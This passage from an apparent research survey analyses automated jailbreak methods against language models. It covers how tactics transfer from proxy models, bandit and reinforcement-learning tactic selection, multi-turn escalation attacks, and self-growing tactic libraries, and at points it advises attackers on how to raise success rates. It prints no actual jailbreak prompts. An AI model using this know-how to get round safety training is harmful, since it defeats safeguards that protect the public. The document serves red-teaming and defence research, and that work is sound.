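| Social engineering | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Linguistic changes | 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Encoding and reversal | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
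| Hidden text and obfuscation | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Overrides and personas | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The rank correlation between two targets is 1 if they have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. It averages −0.03 over the 15 pairs of targets in this table, so an attacker who knows the order on one of these models learns almost nothing, on average, about the order on another. The most similar pair, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a correlation of 0.67, although they come from different companies.

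The ranks probably exaggerate the differences, partly because of the early bad luck mentioned above and partly because they don't show the size of the gaps. If tactics A, B and C work on 85%, 84% and 83% of requests on the proxy and on 80%, 82% and 84% on the target, the order has reversed, but an attacker who carries over A does only 4 points worse than with C.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured both kinds of change under much tighter control. They started from 75 one-billion-parameter base models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 datasets. They made two safety-trained versions of each base model, changing only the order of the training examples, and compared how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse the same jailbreak prompts.

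| What differs between the two models | Best of 91 templates stays the best | A lead of 10 to 20 points between templates reverses | Success of the best tenth of prompts, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 67% | 2.2% | 99% |
| Pretraining run, on the same data | 27% | 25.3% | 93% |

Changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference. A lead of 10 to 20 points reversed 26.6% of the time, and the best tenth of prompts kept 92% of their success.

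So even a proxy made the same way as the target usually has a different best template, but most of what works on one still works on the other. An attacker should therefore carry over several good tactics instead of only the best one. The last column makes the proxy look somewhat better than it is, because each prompt combines a tactic with a request, and some requests are easy on every model. The template figures are noisy because each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, but this noise affects both rows.

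These are very small models that share an architecture and safety-training data. Models from different companies differ in more ways, so the 27% is probably too high for an attacker who practises on Llama and attacks GPT. The first row suggests that another model built on the target's own base model is by far the best proxy. An attacker may be able to get one when a company has adapted an open model for its product, but not when the base model is private.

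### Choosing a proxy

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied how to predict which jailbreaks would transfer. They applied 33 tactics to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open models, collecting ten replies to each prompt. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score over the ten replies. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal representations, and measured how much the two sets overlapped.

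Angell and colleagues found that strong jailbreaks transferred more often, and that strength on one model better predicted success on another when the models were similar. Transfer was never poor between very similar models, but it varied a lot between dissimilar ones. An attacker can measure strength on a proxy by repeating each attempt several times. MAJIC records only one verdict per attempt, so it doesn't measure strength. An attacker can't measure a proxy's similarity to a hosted target, because that requires access to the internals of both models. In the same study, training a proxy to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests made jailbreaks transfer better.

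Li and colleagues wrote prompts against one model and sent them unchanged to others, and even the best attack succeeded only about 43% of the time on average. Transferring only the choice of tactic is easier than transferring finished prompts, because the attacker can still write new wording for the target.

A well-defended proxy seems to be better than a weak one. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes attackers trained by reinforcement learning to conduct whole conversations. Those trained against a weaker target did worse on other models, while training against stronger targets, or a mixture of targets, improved transfer. A well-defended proxy also suits MAJIC, because its matrix comes entirely from what happens after a first failure. But if every second attempt fails too, all the rates are 0 and the softmax gives equal probabilities.

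### When the starting information is out of date

Information from a proxy can be wrong from the start or become wrong when the provider changes the model or its filters. Shukla and colleagues let their bandits keep learning during the attack partly because earlier preferences may be stale. How fast an attacker recovers depends on how much weight they give the old results.

Suppose tactic A worked on 8 of 10 requests on the proxy. If the attacker uses Thompson sampling and counts these results as though they came from the target, A starts at Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The target then refuses A five times in a row. The distribution becomes Beta(9, 8), with a mean of 0.53, still slightly above the 0.5 of an untried tactic. Without the proxy results, the five refusals would have lowered A's mean to 0.14.

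More trials on the proxy make the problem worse. With 80 successes in 100 proxy attempts, the mean would still be 0.76 after the five refusals. The extra trials make the attacker more certain about the proxy, but not about whether the target behaves the same way.

One remedy is to give each proxy result less weight than a result from the target. If each counts for a fifth, 8 successes in 10 become 1.6 successes and 0.4 failures, and A starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4). Its mean is 0.65 at first and 0.29 after five refusals. The attacker still tries A early but gives up on it much sooner. The weight should depend on how closely the proxy resembles the target, with a high weight for a model with the same base and a low one for a model from another company.

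Selective records can also make the starting estimates too optimistic. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) gives stored tactics Beta distributions based on earlier attempts, but it keeps only the steps that improved a prompt and belonged to an attack that eventually succeeded. Before adding this evidence, it sets both parameters to 0.001, so the prior has almost no weight. If each kept step counts as one success, a tactic with a single kept step would start with a mean of 0.999, however often it had failed elsewhere. One refusal would lower that mean to 0.5, but the optimism would last longer for tactics with many kept steps.

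### Predicting refusals with a small model

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, trained a small model to predict how the target would respond, whereas a proxy usually answers requests itself. They wrote 75 prompts for each of 80 harmful questions, all using the same splitting tactic, and sent each prompt to the target 20 times. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on pairs of prompts for the same question to predict which would succeed more often.

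Predicting a prompt's success rate directly had been only about 60% accurate. Success rates vary widely between topics, so a model that has learned the typical rate for one topic will be wrong about another. Comparing two prompts for the same question avoids this problem.

The table gives the accuracy on 20 questions that were not in the training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Target | Which prompt avoids a refusal more often (%) | Which prompt gets a harmful answer more often (%) |
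|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.7 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.1 | 69.2 |
| Qwen | 79.2 | 73.5 |

Zhang and colleagues counted any reply of 300 characters or fewer as a refusal. The small model predicted refusals more accurately than harmful answers on all three targets. Another model judges whether an answer is harmful, which adds noise, and a long answer may still avoid the question. Accuracy on harmful answers was higher, at 83% to 84%, for new prompts about questions in the training data. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 points, so accuracy on all pairs would probably be lower.

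Trying prompts in the predicted order reduced the expected number of messages before the first success by 62% to 88%, depending on the target and the dataset. On GPT-4o mini with HarmBench questions, the number fell from 65.5 to 14.7. The baseline is weak because an attacker using the unsorted list sends each useless prompt 20 times before moving on. The average prompt in that test worked 42.5% of the time, so most of the 65.5 messages must come from a few hard questions with many useless prompts. An attacker who switched prompts after each refusal would gain less from the predictions.

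Collecting training data for the 60 training questions also took 60 × 75 × 20 = 90,000 messages to the target. At a saving of 51 messages per request, the attacker would need to attack about 1,800 more requests to make up for them, and would first have shown the provider a very large number of harmful requests. The predictions cover only different wordings of one tactic, so they don't yet help an attacker choose between tactics.

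An attacker who can read a model's internal activations can predict refusals without waiting for complete replies. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) trains simple classifiers on these activations and uses their predictions to guide the search for a jailbreak. An attacker with black-box access can do this only on an open proxy model, and the result may not transfer to the target.

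## Using the whole history of attempts and the conversation

A bandit algorithm doesn't use information about which tactics have already failed on the current request, and MAJIC's transition matrix uses only the last one. An attacker could instead use the whole history: every earlier prompt, every reply and, in a conversation, the messages still in the target's context.

### Markov decision processes

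A Markov decision process is a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice can affect the later ones. It has five parts:

- The state $s$ is what the attacker knows when choosing, such as which tactics have failed and how many messages are left.
- The action $a$ is what the attacker does next, such as trying tactic B.
- The transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the chance of each new state $s'$ after that action.
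- The reward $r$ might be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- The policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action.

The value of an action is its expected reward plus the value of the best action afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

This is the value that Q-learning estimates, with $\gamma$ as the discount factor. A bandit has only one state, so an action always has the same value. In a Markov decision process, an action's value depends on what has already happened and on what the action makes possible next.

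Suppose the attacker can send two messages per request. Tactic A works 30% of the time, whatever came before. B works 20% of the time. C works 10% of the time as an opening, but 60% of the time after B has failed. A bandit algorithm would settle on A, and using A twice succeeds on 51% of requests, while using B and then C succeeds on $0.2+0.8\times0.6=68\%$. B is therefore the better opening, even though A is more likely to work on the first message. If the attacker can send only one message, A is better.

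The policy cannot respond to anything the state leaves out, but a fuller state takes more data to learn from. Most methods therefore summarise the history as a list of numbers and train a neural network to generalise between similar histories.

### Policies that see only the current prompt

The first methods of this kind for jailbreaking used very small states. *RL-JACK* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to choose among ten ways for an attacker model to rewrite a request. Seven put the request in a new context, and three edit the existing prompt. The state is a numerical summary of the current prompt and omits the target's reply to save computation. The reward is the similarity between the target's reply and a reference answer from a model without safety training.

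The same group's RLbreaker, from *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024), works similarly but chooses among five ways of editing a prompt template. It succeeded on 52.5% of requests against Llama 2 70B, compared with 15.0% for GPTFuzzer, an earlier method that picks its edits at random.

RL-JACK reports an even larger gap between a trained policy and a random one. The trained policy succeeded on 89.7% of requests against Vicuna 7B, and the random policy on 2.0%. A random policy opens with each tactic a tenth of the time, so no opening tactic can have worked on more than about 20% of requests. Either most of the trained policy's successes came from combinations of tactics, or something else put the random policy at a disadvantage.

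The success rates in the two papers aren't comparable because the papers use different judges. *RL-JACK* reports a 59.7% success rate for GPTFuzzer on GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-3.5 as the judge, while the RLbreaker paper reports 10.3% with GPT-4 as the judge. The replies were probably the same, since both papers list the same average similarity for them to four decimal places.

### Adding past attempts to the state

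The input to RLbreaker's policy includes the prompt but not the target model's reply, so the policy can't distinguish a flat refusal from a nearly complete answer to the same prompt. *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps RLbreaker's five edits and reward but adds past attempts to the policy's state. For each attempt, it records a summary of the prompt, four features of the reply, the reward and the edit.

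A simple version places the last $K$ records side by side. The full version uses attention, a mechanism that weights past attempts by their relevance to the current prompt:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \tilde h=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is a learned relevance score for attempt $i$, and $v_i$ is a transformed version of that attempt's record. If three past attempts have relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The policy takes the current prompt and the weighted sum $\tilde h$ as input.

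Yoon and colleagues trained the policy on 364 AdvBench requests and tested it on the other 156, with up to 50 messages per request. The table gives results for the full version against Llama 3.2 11B. The message counts cover only successful attacks.

| Past attempts in the state | Success rate (%) | Messages per success |
|---|---|---|
| None (RLbreaker) | 37.2 | 21.4 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 85.3 | 17.3 |
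| 3 | 83.3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 89.7 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 95.5 | 6.3 |

A single past attempt added 28 points. This gain cannot come from attention, because a single record always gets a weight of 1. RLbreaker's policy never sees how the target responded, so the gain may come from seeing any feedback at all. Yoon and colleagues did not test the reply features and rewards separately from the past prompts and edits.

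The value of a longer memory is less certain. Training episodes last at most five steps, so the policy has at most four past attempts to use when it makes its last choice. If the history starts afresh with each episode, the versions with four and five past attempts get the same information in training. Yet the version with five succeeded on nine more requests and used about a third as many messages per success. This suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, and the paper gives only one result for each setting.

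A simple version that places five records side by side, without attention, succeeded on only 60.3% of requests against Llama, slightly below the rate with a single past attempt. Each state in that version has about 6,200 numbers, roughly three times as many as in the attention version, which may be too many to learn from with 364 training requests. Against GPT-OSS-20B, however, the simple version achieved most of the full version's gain over RLbreaker. RLbreaker succeeded on 4.5% of requests, the simple version on 74.8% and the full version on 85.3%.

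The attention formula also ignores the order of the attempts, because it takes a weighted sum of them. Trying A and then B gives the same $\tilde h$ as trying B and then A, unless the current prompt or the records themselves differ. So the policy may be learning which past attempts were informative more than which sequences work.

The four reply features are crude. One flags refusals by keyword, and another is the share of five "toxic" keywords that appear in the reply. The other two measure length, although the paper calls one "perplexity", which normally means how hard a text is to predict. The past rewards are more informative, but they require a reference answer to every new request. An attacker who can get one from a model without safety training already has an answer, so the attack is worthwhile only if the target's answer would be better.

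History helped much less on easier targets. RLbreaker already succeeded on 98.7% of requests against Gemma 3 12B and 89.7% against Qwen3 14B, leaving little room for improvement. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, TrailBlazer's success rate fell from 95.5% to 62.2% on Llama and from 85.3% to 21.8% on GPT-OSS-20B. It still beat RLbreaker by 42 and 21 percentage points, so its advantage on these two targets doesn't depend on a lenient judge.

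The trained policies transferred mainly from the hardest target to the easier ones. A policy trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 93.6% of requests against Llama, while one trained against Llama succeeded on 1.3% of requests against GPT-OSS-20B. Yoon and colleagues also tried to train against hosted models, including GPT-5.2, but stopped after getting account restriction alerts.

### When the target has a memory too

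In TrailBlazer, the attacker keeps a history of past attempts, but the target receives each prompt without that history. In a conversation, the target's reply depends on the earlier messages and replies as well as the new message. An earlier answer can make a harmful follow-up look like a natural continuation, but an earlier refusal stays in the context and may make another refusal more likely.

The natural choice of state is the conversation itself. *MJ* (2026) uses this state, and its policy is a language model that writes the whole next message. *PsychJail* (2026) splits each action into interpreting the situation, choosing a tactic and wording the message, so the choice of tactic remains visible. It trains on a single reward for the whole conversation, which doesn't show which messages deserve the credit.

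Ramesh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Attack Sequences on Large Language Models*, used a bandit instead. They prepared messages in seven categories, such as storytelling, claims of authority and emotional appeals, each meant to shift the context in the attacker's favour. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker sends the plain request.
2. If the target refuses, the algorithm picks a category by the epsilon-greedy rule, choosing at random with probability $\varepsilon$.
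3. The attacker sends a message from that category in the same conversation.
4. A judge marks the reply as harmful (1) or not (0). During training, the algorithm subtracts a cost and updates the category's average.

Ramesh and colleagues report a success rate of 95%, compared with 35% for PAIR. On types of harm they had left out of training, the average was 92%. They mainly targeted small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The only hosted model they tested was Cohere's Command R, where the success rate was 91%.

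The judge gives some reason to doubt these figures. Its instructions are to check whether a text contains unsafe content, not whether it answers the original request. It also wrongly flagged 4.4% of harmless texts in a validation set, and it has many chances to make that mistake in a long conversation.

It is also unclear whether the algorithm learns a sequence of categories. The published version keeps one average per category and doesn't record the turn or the previous message, so it can't learn that a category works better late than early. After training, the attacker would use the category with the highest average at every turn, apart from occasional random choices. However, Ramesh and colleagues' charts show the mix of categories changing over a conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reassurances about ethics are more common early on and dilemmas are more common later.

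### Why the theoretical bound does not fit

Ramesh and colleagues also derive a limit on wasted choices. Let $N_i$ be the number of times the algorithm picks category $i$ in $T$ choices, and let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between that category's average reward and the best category's. Their theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_i]\le\frac{2\log T}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

With a gap of 0.5 and 1,000 choices, the algorithm should pick an inferior category at most about 55 times on average.

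The theorem requires each category to have a fixed average reward, but the method assumes that each message changes the effect of the next. Suppose tactic A never works by itself, B works 10% of the time as an opening and 60% of the time after A, and C always works 20% of the time. B's average reward isn't fixed because it depends on how often A comes first. A's average is 0, so the bandit learns to avoid it. Yet with two messages, A then B succeeds on 60% of requests, compared with 36% for C twice. In a Markov decision process, A would get a high value as an opening because it leads to a state in which B works well.

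Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that rewards depend on earlier messages and say that this makes the bound harder to derive. But their proof uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality for independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their list of limitations covers small gaps, judge errors and short runs, but not this dependence.

The penalty that the algorithm subtracts is another problem, because part of it grows with $\log(1+t)$, where $t$ is the index of the choice. The same success therefore brings a smaller reward later on, so the average reward would change over time even if the success rates stayed the same.

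The theorem can fail even with fixed averages. The introduction mentions an $\varepsilon$ that falls over time, but the algorithm lists it as a constant. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, seven categories and 10,000 choices, random exploration alone picks each category about 143 times, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 74 for a category with a gap of 0.5.

The bound would also be of little use within one conversation, because with ten messages it falls below ten only if the gap is larger than 0.68. The attack might still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

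### How much of the conversation matters

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much an attack depends on its earlier messages. They took successful conversations, removed messages from the beginning, and resent the rest in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to reach the same score. In two-message attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half of the time.

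This may understate how much history matters. The target writes new replies in each replay, and Wei and colleagues count the shortest version that reaches the required score, so a lucky reply can make an earlier message look unnecessary. The removed messages may also have helped the attacker find the later ones.

Wei and colleagues then used the method to continue failed attacks. After five unsuccessful turns, the attacker got five more. It could continue the whole conversation, go back to its highest-scoring turn, or go back to that turn and keep only the shortest history that reproduced its score. The table gives final success rates in percent on 159 HarmBench requests for X-Teaming, an attack that uses several AI agents to plan and revise conversations.

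| Target | After five turns | Whole conversation | Best turn, full history | Best turn, short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9 | 34.0 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 95.6 |

Going back to the best turn helped surprisingly little unless the attacker also shortened the history. Old messages may make the target more cautious even when they led to progress. The benefit may also come from the several replays needed to find the short history, since each is another chance to get a useful reply. If the replays did not count towards the five extra turns, the last method also had a larger query budget.

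Whether to remember an attempt and whether to leave it in the conversation are separate decisions. A record of failures can help the attacker choose the next tactic, but leaving those failures in the target's context may hurt the attack.

Some training methods reward every message in a successful conversation, even unnecessary ones. Wei and colleagues reduced the reward for messages that the replays had shown to be unnecessary, which raised success rates by an average of 6.9 points across nine combinations of target and benchmark.

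An attacker may not need to read the replies during the attack. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model to write every message of a conversation in advance. It succeeded on an average of 80.1% of AdvBench requests across three targets, with one attempt per request. Feng and colleagues argue that reacting to replies can distract an attacker from its goal, because the attacker may answer an early, harmless deflection with a harmless follow-up. But their attacker learned from replies during training, and the targets in their main tests were fairly small or lightweight models. The attacker in *SEMA-Auto* (2026) can see the target's replies.

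### Separating skill from budget

Attacks on conversations differ in how they write messages, when they retry, how many messages they may send and who judges the result. *MT-JailBench* separates these factors by dividing each attack into five interchangeable parts:

- The strategy sets the overall approach, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
- Prompt generation writes the messages, either in advance or in response to the conversation.
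- Evaluation scores the replies.
- Refinement rewrites a message that failed.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, go back or stop.

The benchmark compares five published attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. In the generous setting, each attack follows its original design and may send up to 50 messages. In the limited setting, it may send up to ten messages and retry each turn up to three times, but it cannot start over. The table gives success rates in percent against GPT-5, first as scored by each attack's own judge, then counting only the successes that three judges all accept.

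| Attack | Own judge, 50 messages | Own judge, 10 messages | Three judges, 50 messages | Three judges, 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo, which gradually steers a conversation towards the harmful request, went from last place to second. It came first on the other three targets under the strictest conditions. Chain of Attack lost 35 points from the smaller budget alone, which means that much of its original lead came from longer searches. Foot-in-the-Door lost little from the smaller budget but 59 points from the stricter judging.

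The three-judge figures may be unfair to attacks with lenient judges, because a false success ends an attack early, as it did for TAP with a weaker judge. With a stricter internal judge, Foot-in-the-Door might have continued and found some real successes.

*MT-JailBench* started from Crescendo and swapped in components from the other attacks to compare their effects. Changing how the attack writes messages made the largest difference, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. The two best message-writing components, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, both respond to the conversation, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. This is some evidence that reading the replies helps, but the components differ in other ways too, and SEMA shows that an attack that plans its messages in advance can do well after training.

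CrescendoX combines Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Across 21 targets, its success rate averaged 16 points higher than that of Crescendo (which has different rules for retrying and changing direction) and 20 points higher than that of X-Teaming (which has different message writing). So better rules for what to do after a failure seem to help nearly as much as using Crescendo's writing instead of X-Teaming's. Both attacks write strong messages, and switching to a weaker writer would presumably lower the success rate by more than 20 points.

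The gain from X-Teaming's rules was 31 points on Grok 4.1 Fast, 14 on GPT-5 and less than one on Gemini 3 Pro. Crescendo did better with its own rules on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by ten and five requests out of 159, respectively.

The choice of opening strategy may matter less as a conversation goes on. X-Teaming starts each run with a different strategy, and its first messages to GPT-4o varied more between runs than Crescendo's (average similarity 0.77 versus 0.81). Over whole conversations, the averages were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.82. *MT-JailBench* suggests that conversations with different openings may converge because they all have to reach the same harmful request.

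## Building and reusing a library of tactics

Most of the methods above choose from a list of tactics that people compiled in advance, so they fail if nothing on the list works against the target. Several systems therefore add to the list as they attack. They judge each attempt, summarise what worked or failed, store the summary, and retrieve it when a similar case comes up.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that some automated attack systems keep finished prompts, while others keep descriptions of tactics or whole attack algorithms. This choice determines whether what a system learns from one request can help with another. The paper also criticizes most of these systems for recording what worked but not the conditions that made it work.

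### Turning a better score into a tactic

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, built an influential early library. AutoDAN-Turbo starts with no tactics and works like this:

1. The attacker model tries 50 practice requests using any approach it can think of, and a judge scores the replies.
2. The system picks two attempts from the log, one with a higher score than the other. A summariser model compares the prompts and writes up the difference as a named tactic, with a definition and an example.
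3. The system files the tactic under an embedding of the reply to the weaker attempt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar lists.
4. When a later attempt gets a similar reply, the system retrieves the tactics filed under such replies and prefers those with the largest gains in score.

The lookup in step 4 relies on the target's reply, so it can't help with the first message, which AutoDAN-Turbo writes without any stored tactic. A tactic can also enter the library because of one lucky reply, since the evidence for it is a single pair of attempts.

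AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on average on 57.7% of HarmBench requests across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for the best of five other methods. It had already been run on the same requests for five rounds, but the other methods were given the same total number of attempts. Its success rates on new requests were less than 4 percentage points lower, so memorised solutions can't explain much of the lead.

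With the library in place, a successful attack took 6.7 messages on average, compared with 52.6 for PAIR. But according to *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), building the library takes about 60,000 model calls. Even if only a third of those went to the target, the attacker would need more than 400 successful attacks to save that many messages relative to PAIR.

### ASTRA step by step

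AutoDAN-Turbo extracts its tactics from improvements. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, describe a system that stores a lesson from every attempt, including complete failures. ASTRA handles a request like this:

1. It computes an embedding of the request and retrieves the entries filed under the most similar earlier requests, up to three from each of three stores.
2. The attacker model writes a prompt with the help of these entries. If ASTRA finds nothing relevant, the attacker model invents an approach.
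3. GPT-4o scores the reply from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counts as a success.
4. Another model call analyses the attempt, and ASTRA files the result by score.

| Store | Score | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10 | A description of the tactic, guidelines for using it and an example |
| Promising | Above 5 but below 10 | What worked, what held it back and how to improve it |
| Ineffective | 5 or less | Why it failed and what to avoid |

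Suppose the attacker has a new request that resembles three earlier ones. Tactic A scored 10 on the first, B scored 7 on the second, and C scored 2 on the third. The attacker model then gets advice to build on A, fix the weakness in B, and avoid C.

Each entry in the library comes from one attempt, and the paper describes no running count of how often a tactic has worked. If a tactic succeeds on one request and fails on a similar one, the attacker model may get advice both to use it and to avoid it.

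ASTRA started with empty stores and had ten messages per request. Its average success rate on HarmBench across eight targets was 80.6%, compared with 60.0% for the best of six other methods. Its rates ranged from 98.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 36.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the results on five of the targets when Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Version | Average success rate (%) |
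|---|---|
| Full system | 71.9 |
| No ineffective store | 65.4 |
| No promising store | 65.3 |
| Pass-or-fail verdicts instead of scores | 62.1 |
| Raw logs instead of summaries | 61.7 |
| No effective store | 58.6 |
| No retrieval | 48.5 |

Records of past successes helped most, but records of failures also helped. Summaries beat raw logs by 10 points, perhaps because it is hard for the attacker model to extract a general lesson from a long log while also writing a prompt. Pass-or-fail verdicts presumably leave the promising store empty, which would explain most of that version's loss.

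Retrieval added 23 points, but it's unclear how much of this gain depends on finding *similar* requests. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random retrieval, which would help to settle this. If ASTRA repeats the lookup after each failure, the closest matches will be its own earlier attempts at the same request. Some of the gain would then come from having a record of those attempts, which doesn't require a library.

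### Storing prompts or rules

JailExpert stores past successes in a much more concrete form. In *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) filled it with 163 to 328 successes per target model, taken from four published attack methods. Each entry holds the original request, the rewriting method and template applied to it, the finished prompt, and counts of successes and failures.

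Searching hundreds of entries one by one would waste messages, so JailExpert groups them. If $\Phi$ is the embedding, $I$ the original request and $J$ the finished prompt, it groups entries by

$$\Delta=\Phi(J)-\Phi(I).$$

This difference measures how the disguise shifted the request's meaning. Two prompts that apply the same tactic to different subjects may have quite different embeddings, but their shifts should be similar, so the prompts should end up in the same group.

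For a new request, JailExpert builds one candidate prompt per group, using the group's most common and successful pattern. It first sends the candidates that best match their group's typical shift. If a candidate fails, JailExpert tries a similar past success from the same group before moving on to the next group. It updates the counts as it goes.

*SRTJ* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) stores general rules. Each rule describes a tactic in words, labels features such as tone and format, and records how often the system has used it and how often it worked. SRTJ sorts the rules into short-, middle- and long-term memory and promotes or demotes them according to their success rates.

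SRTJ chooses rules using answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that finds combinations satisfying a list of constraints. The constraints exclude combinations that contain conflicting rules or have already failed. A language model then turns the chosen rules into a prompt.

Suppose SRTJ combines rules A and B and the attempt fails. It won't use that exact combination again for the rest of the request, but it can still combine A with C. It also records a failure for both A and B, even if only B caused it. This error should matter less once A has been used with many different rules.

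| System | What it stores | How it finds an entry | How it uses failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Tactics inferred from gains in score | Similarity of the target's last reply | Advises against tactics that brought small gains |
| ASTRA | A summary of each attempt | Similarity of the request | Stores the reasons and what to avoid |
| JailExpert | Successful prompts, with counts | Shift in meaning caused by the disguise | Adds to the failure count |
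| SRTJ | General rules, with counts | Logical constraints | Lowers the rules' success rates and bars the combination |

Rules take up much less space than raw prompts. In one comparison, SRTJ had 56 rules totaling about 45,000 tokens (word fragments), while a library of raw successful prompts had 171 entries totaling 278,000 tokens. Replacing the rules with the raw prompts lowered the success rate on Llama 3 8B more than removing the logic solver did. But the replacement also removed the sorting into three levels of memory, which may have caused part of the drop.

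### Adding tactics from outside

A library that grows only from an attacker model's own attempts tends to become repetitive. Liu, Li and colleagues (*STAR*, 2026) call this "strategy collapse". They found that AutoDAN-Turbo's tactics fell into a few familiar patterns, probably because the system keeps reusing tactics that already score well.

AutoDAN-Turbo's own results suggest that outside tactics can help at that point. After 3,000 attempts without a new tactic, its developers added seven tactics from published papers. The success rate rose by 4 to 5 points in three of four tests, and the library grew by 12 to 14 tactics, so the system must have developed some new ones from the seven. Adding the same tactics to an empty library at the start raised success by at most 2 points. (The fourth test reports a gain of 8 points over a baseline of 73.8%, but the same paper elsewhere gives that baseline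 as 83.8%, which would mean a small loss.)

AutoRedTeamer automates the search for new tactics. One agent looks for recent jailbreak papers, scores them for novelty and reported performance, and writes code for the promising tactics. It also proposes new combinations of the ideas it finds, then tests each tactic on a sample of HarmBench requests and revises those that succeed less than 30% of the time. The system started with four human-designed tactics and added eight. On Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded on 75% of requests with the human-designed tactics alone, 78% with the added ones alone, and 82% with both (86% in the paper's text).

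DARWIN, the successor to MAJIC, extends its pool from 50 tactics to 200 in three ways:

- It searches public platforms for new tactics.
- It recombines and alters the tactics it has, using a genetic algorithm.
- After a refusal, it analyses the reason and revises the tactic that failed.

DARWIN discards newly found or recombined tactics that closely resemble existing ones. It tests the rest on a local safety-trained model and keeps those whose success rate exceeds a threshold.

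When there are many candidates, testing each on only a few requests would let in many weak tactics. A tactic that works on 20% of requests overall has a 32% chance of reaching a 30% threshold in a test of 10 requests, but only about a 1% chance in a test of 100. Because DARWIN tests on a local model, it would also reject tactics that work only on the real target.

Qi and colleagues removed each source of new tactics in turn, starting from the same 50 tactics. The table gives HarmBench success rates in percent.

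| Version | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 78.2 |
| No reflection on refusals | 91.5 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 59.0 |
| No recombination | 89.5 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 56.5 |
| No outside search | 86.0 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 52.0 |

Outside search contributed the most on every target. The three losses on Claude Sonnet 4.6 add up to 67 points, which is most of the full system's success rate, so the sources probably reinforce one another. For example, recombination has more material to combine when the search keeps adding to it. Unlike AutoDAN-Turbo's developers, Qi and colleagues did not use the test requests to build the pool.

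### Better tactics or better choosing?

Qi and colleagues also compared DARWIN with random choice from 200 tactics that came from outside search alone. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, DARWIN succeeded on 78.2% of requests and random choice on 25.2%. The number of tactics can't explain this gap, but the two methods differ both in their tactics and in how they choose among them.

DARWIN reached 65.0% without Markov selection, which gives a rough way to separate the effect of the tactics themselves from the effect of choosing among them. If that version chose at random, about 40 of the 53 points came from having better tactics and revising them after failures, and about 13 came from choosing well. The 40 points may also include the benefit of combining tactics, if that version used only one at a time.

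JailExpert is a cleaner test because Wang and colleagues changed the library but kept the selection method the same. The table shows success rates, in percent, on 110 requests.

| Target | Best library from one attack method | Library from all four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85 | 97 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78 | 96 |

Adding more kinds of tactics raised success by 9 to 18 points. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, since a more varied library has more groups of tactics to try.

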